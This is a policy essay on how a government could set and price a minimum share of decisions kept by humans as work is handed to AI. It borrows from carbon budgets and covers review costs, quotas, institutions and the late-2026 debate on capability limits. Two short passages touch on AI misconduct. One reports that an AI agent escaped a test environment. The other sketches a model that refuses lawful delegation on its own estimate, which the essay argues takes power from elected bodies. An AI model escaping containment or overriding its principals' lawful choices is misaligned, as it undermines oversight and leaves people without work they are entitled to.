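At both floors, AI decides every benefit claim and people decide who gets a garden plot. This is the cheapest plan because it keeps people where AI helps least. Choosing the cheapest option is harmless for carbon, since a tonne saved by insulation does as much good as a tonne saved at a cement works. The same approach works for authority only if the weights are right, meaning that a unit of authority over garden plots matters as much as a unit of authority over benefit claims.

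Suppose the government decides that benefit claims should count triple. Their 25 units become 75, and their retention cost falls from £40 to about £13 per weighted unit. They are still the most expensive class to keep, so even tripling their weight may not return any of them to people. The table shows the results at different weights if the floor is always 40% of the weighted total.

| Weight on benefit claims | Retention cost per weighted unit | Price per weighted unit | Charge per original unit of benefit claims | Original units people keep | Cost of the floor |
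|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | £4 | £4 | 0 of 25 | £70 |
| 3 | £13.33 | £10 | £30 | 0 of 25 | £210 |
| 5 | £8 | £8 | £40 | 6 of 25 | £350 |
| 12 | £3.33 | £3.33 | £40 | 10 of 25 | £430 |

The floor is 40% and AI is equally good in every row, so only the weight differs. The weight determines whether people decide none of the benefit claims or 10 units of them, and it changes the charge for delegating those claims by a factor of ten. If a parliament debated the 40% floor but left the weights to a technical committee, it would be leaving much of the moral judgement to that committee.

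The weights also bring back part of the problem that the floor was supposed to avoid. Ideally, a decision's weight would reflect how much delegating it adds to the loss of control. Officials do not have to value that loss in pounds, but they do have to judge whether delegating a benefit claim is three times or twelve times as harmful as delegating a garden plot.

Surveys might help a government set the weights. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by Britain's data protection regulator, cites a finding that 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. But the government would also need to know which decisions people mind most, and by how much.

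### What it costs to keep a decision human

Retention cost depends on the quality of decisions as well as staff time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks. The tool is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. If an error takes 300 minutes, fixing the extra errors uses up half the time saved, and the retention cost is 9 minutes a task.

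The retention cost can be negative. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of checking 1,500 social media videos for content that advertisers want to avoid. Human reviewers cost $974, and one of the cheapest AI models cost $28. The published accuracy rates imply roughly 40 mistakes by the people and 160 by the AI, so using people cost about $8 more for each mistake avoided. If a mistake costs an advertiser more than that, people are the better choice. The comparison favours people somewhat, because senior human reviewers helped determine the correct answers, and the AI models date from early 2025 or before.

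For longer professional tasks, most of the cost of using AI can be human review. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on real work from 44 occupations, puts the average cost of an expert doing a task at $361. OpenAI's GPT-5 did it for less than a dollar, but an expert needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to review the result. The experts rated GPT-5's work above a human professional's 39% of the time. If an expert reviewed every result and redid the other 61%, the average saving would be about $55 a task.

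That saving grows quickly as AI improves. With the same review cost but acceptable work 90% of the time, it would be about $238, and review would account for 70% of the remaining cost. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026) reports a similar share in banking customer service, where McKinsey estimated that human oversight often makes up 70–75% of an AI agent's variable running costs. When oversight makes up that much of the cost, dropping it is the most obvious way to save money.

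Lijo's model shows when an organisation would stop checking an AI's work. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to check a task for errors and ten to fix one, while a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time. Checking saves time only if the AI makes errors in more than about 0.85% of tasks. Below that rate, an organisation that counted only its own time would stop checking, and its staff would no longer have effective authority over those tasks. Establishing with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low would take 352 consecutive error-free checks.

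However, a quick review may preserve little authority. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* studied a Los Angeles court where staff lawyers spend about four minutes on each of up to 30,000 debt cases a year. That takes up to 2,000 hours, roughly one lawyer's working year. When researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor, they found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should not have ruled that way. Law students who followed the researchers' detailed guidelines took 14 minutes a case, which would require three and a half times as many hours.

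The relevant cost for an authority floor is therefore the cost per unit of effective authority. If reviewers stop 30% of wrong recommendations, an $86 review provides 0.3 units, so one unit costs about $287, not much less than paying an expert to do the whole task. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that organisations and the public may wrongly assume that human operators will catch every anomaly.

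Organisations can also overestimate what they would gain by removing the reviewers. In one of Azevedo's examples, an AI system gets 67% of its tasks right and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who saw only the finished work would think the AI is much more accurate than it is. Officials should therefore estimate retention costs from the AI's uncorrected output.

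Choosing which cases people see can reduce the cost. In a preliminary test on synthetic documents, *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) estimated that sending 23.7% of documents to lawyers would cut their hours by 76% compared with reviewing everything. Such a system would meet a 40% floor only if each document sent to lawyers counted about twice as much as each of the others.

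### A price of zero today

A floor that does not bind has a price of zero. If AI were still worse than people at allocating garden plots and school places, people would keep those 50 units without any rule, so a floor of 40 would change nothing.

Many minimums for human control would probably not have been binding until recently. In 2024, according to the ICO, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported making decisions about people by solely automated means. In finance, where such systems are more common, only 2% of uses involving automated decisions were fully autonomous. These figures count formal human involvement, so people's actual authority may have been lower, and AI has improved a great deal since.

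A zero price today could still be a mistake if delegation is hard to reverse. Suppose the floor is slack now but will bind in ten years, at a price of £4. A council that permanently delegates one unit a year will leave somebody else to keep an extra unit in that year, at a cost of £4. Discounted at 5%, the charge today should be

£4 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ = £2.46

At the Treasury's new rate of 3%, it would be £2.98. Both figures cover only the tenth year. If the price stayed at £4 every year after that, an irreversible delegation should carry a charge of about £52 at the 5% rate.

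If the council could take the decision back before the tenth year at no cost, the charge should be zero. If it had an even chance of being able to do this, the charge for the tenth year would be £1.23. A council could therefore lower its own charge by signing shorter contracts or keeping the right to recover its data.

The delegation price would rise by 5% a year from £2.46 to £4, as a carbon price does under the Hotelling rule. But the rule fits only delegation that people cannot reverse.

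Delegation that erodes skills falls between the permanent and reversible cases. If capacity decays by a tenth each year, as in the earlier example of a council's housing service, one point of capacity gained from practice today shrinks to 0.35 points in ten years. The charge for a delegation that removes this practice would be about £0.86. Having staff practise nearer the time would be cheaper, as long as somebody who could teach them was still there.

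### Whether anything caps the price

If companies could remove unlimited carbon dioxide from the air at £300 a tonne, nobody would need to make an emissions cut that cost more, so the carbon price could not rise above £300. The nearest equivalent for delegation is to take a decision back and pay a person to make it. That limits the part of the retention cost that comes from wages, but not the part that comes from worse decisions. For example, if an AI system detected cancers that doctors missed, patients could die because diagnosis stayed with doctors. The number of people who can make decisions is also limited, and if people lost control permanently, they could not take decisions back at any price.

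Better tools for reviewers would at least slow the rise in price. The AI assistant in the study of debt cases reduced the time taken by an average of 26%. The same saving would lower the cost of the $86 reviews in *GDPval* to about $64.

A government could also impose a price ceiling. For example, nobody would have to give up more than £20 to keep a unit of authority, even if the country then fell below its floor. At a floor of 60, the ceiling has no effect at first, because the price is £10. The table shows what happens as AI improves and all retention costs rise together.

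| Retention costs compared with today | Price needed to hold a floor of 60 | Yearly cost of holding the floor | Human authority with a £20 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | £10 | £210 | 60 |
| 3 times | £30 | £630 | 50 |
| 9 times | £90 | £1,890 | 30 |
| 27 times | £270 | £5,670 | 0 |

With a fixed price ceiling, human authority shrinks to nothing without anyone voting to lower the minimum. Each step looks reasonable because AI has become so useful that insisting on a human decision seems wasteful. Kulveit and colleagues describe this process, and the ceiling would make it part of the law.

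Holding the floor regardless of cost has the opposite problem, because the yearly cost rises 27-fold in the example, and some of that could be worse medical care or wrongly refused benefits. Bishop's exception to the safe minimum standard is in effect a price ceiling.

Whether to use a price ceiling or hold the floor depends on how much harm falling just below the floor would do, much as in Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities. If the floor is a rough guess and a few units less would do little extra harm, a price ceiling avoids waste. If people could never recover from falling below the floor, it should hold. Since nobody knows which is true, it would be safer for a high price to trigger a new vote on the floor than an automatic exemption. A second, lower floor with no price ceiling could protect the ability to reverse a mistake.

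### Newham's housing lists

Building one of Newham's housing lists by hand costs £90 at the assumed wage, while Domus takes seconds. Suppose each list carries 10 of the country's many millions of units of authority, and tests with planted errors show how much authority the officers who check the lists really have. The table gives the cost per list, including the delegation charge. All its inputs except the £90 are assumptions.

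| How the council makes the list | Staff cost | Units handed over | Total at a price of £0 | Total at £4 | Total at £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | £90 | 0 | £90 | £90 | £90 |
| Domus, approved unread | £0 | 10 | £0 | £40 | £120 |
| Domus, 5-minute check that stops 30% of bad lists | £2.50 | 7 | £2.50 | £30.50 | £86.50 |
| Domus, 30-minute check that stops 80% of bad lists | £15 | 2 | £15 | £23 | £39 |

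The price mainly changes how the council uses the tool. With no price, approving lists unread is cheapest, ignoring the council's own reasons to avoid mistakes. The short check becomes worth its cost above about £0.83 a unit, and the careful check above £2.50. The council would go back to building every list by hand only if the price exceeded £37.50. That threshold is probably too low, because the figures leave out the higher accuracy that the council reports for Domus.

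If the council were charged for each use of the tool regardless of what the officers did, it would have no reason to check more carefully. The benefit comes entirely from basing the charge on effective authority, which requires regular tests.

Newham's costs would also depend on how well AI performs elsewhere. If AI improved at other tasks and the price rose from £4 to £12, the total for a carefully checked list would rise from £23 to £39, even though nothing had changed in Newham. This increase is correct under the calculation, because when authority becomes more expensive for other organisations to keep, it becomes more valuable to keep where doing so is still cheap. A housing manager might find the increase hard to explain to councillors.

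### When a quota or a ban is simpler

A quota could require people to make a fixed share of the decisions in each class. In the four-class example, a 40% quota would meet the country's floor of 40 at a cost of £544, compared with £70 under a single price. But people would decide 10 units of benefit claims, compared with none under the single price. A government that wants people present in every kind of decision can use a quota to ensure this directly, without finding weights that produce the same outcome.

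A quota is also more certain than a price. At £4, organisations are indifferent between delegating decisions about school places and keeping them, so the price alone cannot make them keep exactly half. If the retention cost turned out to be £4.40, they would delegate all 20 units, and human authority would fall to 30. Real decisions vary more within each class, so the response would be less abrupt, but officials would still have to correct the price as they learned how organisations responded.

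Within a single organisation, a flat rule is often enough. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day, with a person checking every one. Trattner argues that the check takes little effort for whoever did the work. When checking is this easy and the decisions are similar, calculating a price for each story would take more effort than it saved.

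Every method needs a definition of delegation. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), a critical think-tank article, reports that AB 1018, a 2025 California bill on automated decisions, defined its subject so broadly that a state agency warned it might cover Excel workbooks. Newham's old spreadsheets might have counted too. A definition that broad would make a harmless tool illegal under a ban, whereas the price for using it would be close to zero, provided that officials recognised how little authority it took over.

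A price does, however, give organisations a reason to understate that authority. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes Colorado rules, effective 1 January 2027, under which the state will presume that an AI ranking influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. An employer who disputes this needs evidence, such as what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to disagree with the ranking. A delegation price could work the same way, counting every AI recommendation as full delegation unless the organisation showed that its reviewers could and did overrule it.

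A ban is best when no plausible saving would justify the delegation, as with launching nuclear weapons, or when one violation could do irreversible harm. It can be set without estimating retention costs or weights, and breaches are easier to identify. For ordinary decisions, a ban can be expensive. British law used to prohibit most solely automated decisions with significant effects on people, but according to the ICO it now allows many more if organisations provide safeguards. The ICO also cites a government estimate that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Banning the algorithms would give up that saving, but a narrower ban on stopping payments without an official's decision might preserve much of it.

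## Who would set the minimum and apply the price

Britain can base a carbon price on a limit because the Climate Change Act 2008 created institutions to choose and defend that limit. The government must set each five-year carbon budget 12 years before it starts, win Parliament's approval, and then publish the policies it expects will meet the budget. The latest of these reports, the UK government's *Carbon budget and growth delivery plan* (2025), estimates that past cuts and policies already under way account for 76% of the reduction from 1990 levels that the sixth budget requires. Newer proposals have to supply the rest by 2037.

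The Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament every year on progress, and ministers who depart from its recommended budget have to publish their reasons.

The courts check the plans. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful, because the minister had approved it without knowing how much each policy would contribute. In May 2024 it ruled against the replacement, because the minister had assumed that every policy would work in full. The 2025 plan lowers its estimates to allow for delays and disappointing results. The judges made ministers do the calculation properly but let them choose the budgets and policies.

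The Act sets no fine for missing a budget, and an ordinary majority in Parliament could repeal it. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to do so. Britain still met its first three budgets, although the 2008 financial crisis and the decline of coal power made that easier.

### What exists for delegation

No British law limits total delegation, but some parts of the carbon system have rough counterparts.

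| Part of the carbon system | Nearest British counterpart for delegation |
|---|---|
| A statute with a national target | Data protection rules on individual automated decisions |
| An independent adviser | The AI Security Institute, a research body inside government |
| A vote in Parliament on each budget | None |
| A published plan and yearly progress reports | Government departments' public records of individual algorithmic tools |
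| Court rulings on the national plan | Court rulings on individual decisions |

The AI Security Institute already advises the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. In a letter of 29 November 2026, it told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript that one of them published (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). But no law gives the institute the job of recommending how much decision-making people should keep, or of reporting each year on how much they have kept.

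Burnham also called for an international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, one of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. This guardrail is close to a capacity floor, but it has no number or test, so Parliament could not vote on it as it voted on the Seventh Carbon Budget, and a court would struggle to decide whether a minister had breached it.

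### Parliaments and regulators

A parliament has the best claim to set an authority floor, because how much say people should keep over their institutions is a question of self-government, and voters can remove the legislators who decide it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that even OpenAI's leaders accept that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

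The main objection is that parliaments are slow. On the carbon timetable, Parliament would have set the floor for 2026 in 2014, three years before researchers published the design behind today's language models. Long notice helps investors in power stations, whose costs and lifetimes are fairly predictable, but it would be much less useful for a technology whose retention costs could triple within one budget period.

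Regulators could act faster. A financial regulator already inspects banks, so it could also test loan officers with planted errors and set a separate floor for its own domain. However, a regulator has no mandate to decide how much control the public should give up, and it depends on the firms it supervises for most of its information on retention costs. A bank that wants a lower floor has an incentive to exaggerate those costs.

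The work could be divided as it is in the carbon system. Parliament would vote on the floors and the main weights, since choosing the weights involves much of the moral judgement. Regulators would measure effective authority and recalculate the price about once a year. A statutory adviser would report on whether the floors were still high enough.

### AI companies

AI companies know their systems best and can act within days. They can also reach every customer at once by changing the model. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI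 agent escaped from a test environment. So companies will sometimes accept costly delays for safety even when no law requires them to.

AI companies sell delegation. A higher authority floor means fewer customers, so a company that chose the floor would be limiting its own market. Its customers' employees, tenants and patients would have no say in the choice. In June, OpenAI's leaders rejected the idea of automating everything, as TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported, but a company could hold that position while automating 99% of decisions.

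Competition would also make it hard for one company to keep a strict minimum on its own. OpenAI calls for shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

### AI systems that refuse

A company could also train its AI systems to apply a minimum or a price themselves, which would cover the many small choices an agent makes during a long task.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, has some of the same elements. THE Journal reported that it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code governs how a model behaves once it has been given a task but doesn't limit how many tasks people give it, so a perfectly obedient model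 could still make every decision in the country.

Suppose, though, that a model did limit delegation. A council officer asks it to allocate a flat, which would be lawful and save £30. The model prices each unit of authority at £4 and estimates that the decision carries eight units. The cost of £32 exceeds the saving, so it refuses. If it had estimated seven units, the cost would have been £28 and it would have allocated the flat.

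If an elected council decided to delegate this task and an AI system overruled it based on its own estimate, the system would be exercising the power that the minimum is meant to keep with people. If 300 councils used the same model, a small change in its training could end the delegation in all of them on the same day, and perhaps nobody outside the company that trains it would know why.

An AI system could apply a delegation price without having the power to set it, if a public body set and published the price. A shop's till similarly adds value-added tax at a rate that Parliament sets, and customers can check the sum.

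The reply works only if the system has little room for judgement. Even with a published price of £4, the system must estimate the units of authority and the saving, and in the example a difference of one unit in either direction changed the result. Officials would therefore need to publish the number of units for each class of decision as well as the price. The system should show its calculation, and an authorised person should be able to overrule it and record the reason. The system would then be enforcing a public rule under human supervision.

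A system's refusal to choose a household preserves human authority only if someone can still take over. If the system sets out the facts for an officer, the decision returns to a person. But the flat stays empty if the system simply stops and the council has already cut its caseworkers' posts.

### Delegation that moves abroad

Britain can meet its carbon budgets by importing steel it used to make, and a national authority floor could fail in the same way. Suppose a country makes 100 units of decisions and requires people to make at least 40% of them. Firms then move 30 units to foreign subsidiaries, where AI makes them all. The total at home falls to 70 units, so the minimum people must make falls from 40 units to 28. The country could still meet its floor with people making 12 fewer units of the same decisions.

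An absolute floor of 40 units would prevent this loss. But the organisations that stayed would have to keep 57% of their decisions with people, up from 40%, which would give more of them a reason to leave.

For carbon, one remedy is to charge for emissions in imports, as the EU does from 2026 for goods such as steel and cement. A government could similarly count a decision where the affected person lives, rather than where the computer is. European data protection law already works partly like this, since it applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. If a British bank's subsidiary in Singapore used AI to judge a loan application from Leeds, the decision would count towards the British total.

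This would be easier for loans and job applications than for decisions without an identifiable subject, such as where a multinational company builds its next factory. Enforcement would also depend on foreign firms' records.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but the harm from delegating a decision to AI depends on where it happens. If Singapore lets AI run its buses, people in Britain lose no say over British buses. They could still lose influence indirectly if countries that delegated more grew richer or stronger and others felt they had to copy them.

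That fear already shapes policy. In September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI standards at the United Nations, hours after President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that the White House was wary of measures that could make American firms fall behind Asian rivals. An authority floor would face the same resistance because it immediately burdens the country that adopts it.

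### Pressure to lower the floor

The delegation price also measures the incentive to lobby against the floor, because it is what organisations would save if the floor fell by one unit. In the four-class example, cutting the floor from 60 units to 50 would save them £100 a year at first, and £900 a year once retention costs had risen ninefold. The pressure on politicians would therefore grow as AI improved, even if the floor stayed the same.

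Carbon limits have an advantage here, because the companies that make heat pumps and wind turbines profit from strict budgets. The natural defenders of an authority floor would be people who make decisions for a living, such as lawyers, doctors and civil servants. Their support would help, but they would probably defend their own work first, whether or not that was the cheapest or most important place to keep human control. In the review of DECC's carbon values, Helm observed that governments very rarely choose the cheapest policies and often adopt expensive ones first. For the same reason, an authority floor could cost much more than calculated.

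Opponents of a floor would be rich and well organised. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of OpenAI's policy ideas but pointed to its executives' role in Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for policies the industry favours. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor. The entire public would lose from a lower floor, but each person would lose too little to campaign about it.

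A parliament could make it harder to lower the minimum by accident. Under the Climate Change Act, the government has to obtain the Committee's advice before it changes a carbon budget. A law on delegation could include a similar requirement and also delay any cut in the minimum until after the next election. A determined majority could still lower the minimum under these rules, and in a democracy it should be able to.

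### The capability limits proposed in late 2026

Within two weeks in November and December 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about how to limit AI. Their exchange gives some evidence of how hard it would be to agree on any limit.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, opened it on 22 November. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and proposed that developers compare models by how well they do so. The measure is

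perplexity = e^L

where L, the loss, is the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next). A model that always gave the right word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers to go below some value until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

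On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They backed perplexity as the measure. Constantin noted that they did not specify a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

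Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as coding and receive rewards for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

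| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that the capabilities of models anyone can download also grew at a fixed perplexity, about half as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

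Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

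The third drawback is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has evidence that flawed tasks in this kind of training contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, and would have outside auditors work inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues share many of the doubts about perplexity but would still adopt a limit, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think an imperfect standard would slow progress somewhat and that people could improve it later. Baumol and Oates similarly advised starting with an arbitrary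 pollution standard and revising it.

An authority floor would be open to the same kind of gaming. A company can raise a model's perplexity without weakening the model, and a bank can add human approvals without giving anyone more control. Testing the finished model, or testing whether reviewers stop bad decisions, would be a better measure but takes more work. Agreeing on a measure may be harder for authority than for AI models, because developers already calculate perplexity.

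The 2026 proposals are also further from setting a minimum than their language about human control suggests. They limit what AI can do, not how much people hand over to it. If every company froze its models at today's level, councils, banks and ministries could still keep delegating until people decided almost nothing. No government or company has yet specified how much control humans must keep. Climate diplomacy had a similar gap. Governments promised in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not agree on a 2°C limit until 2010.

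A limit on capability could still make an authority floor easier to keep. Slower progress would delay the rise in retention costs and give a parliament more time to find out what the floor was protecting.
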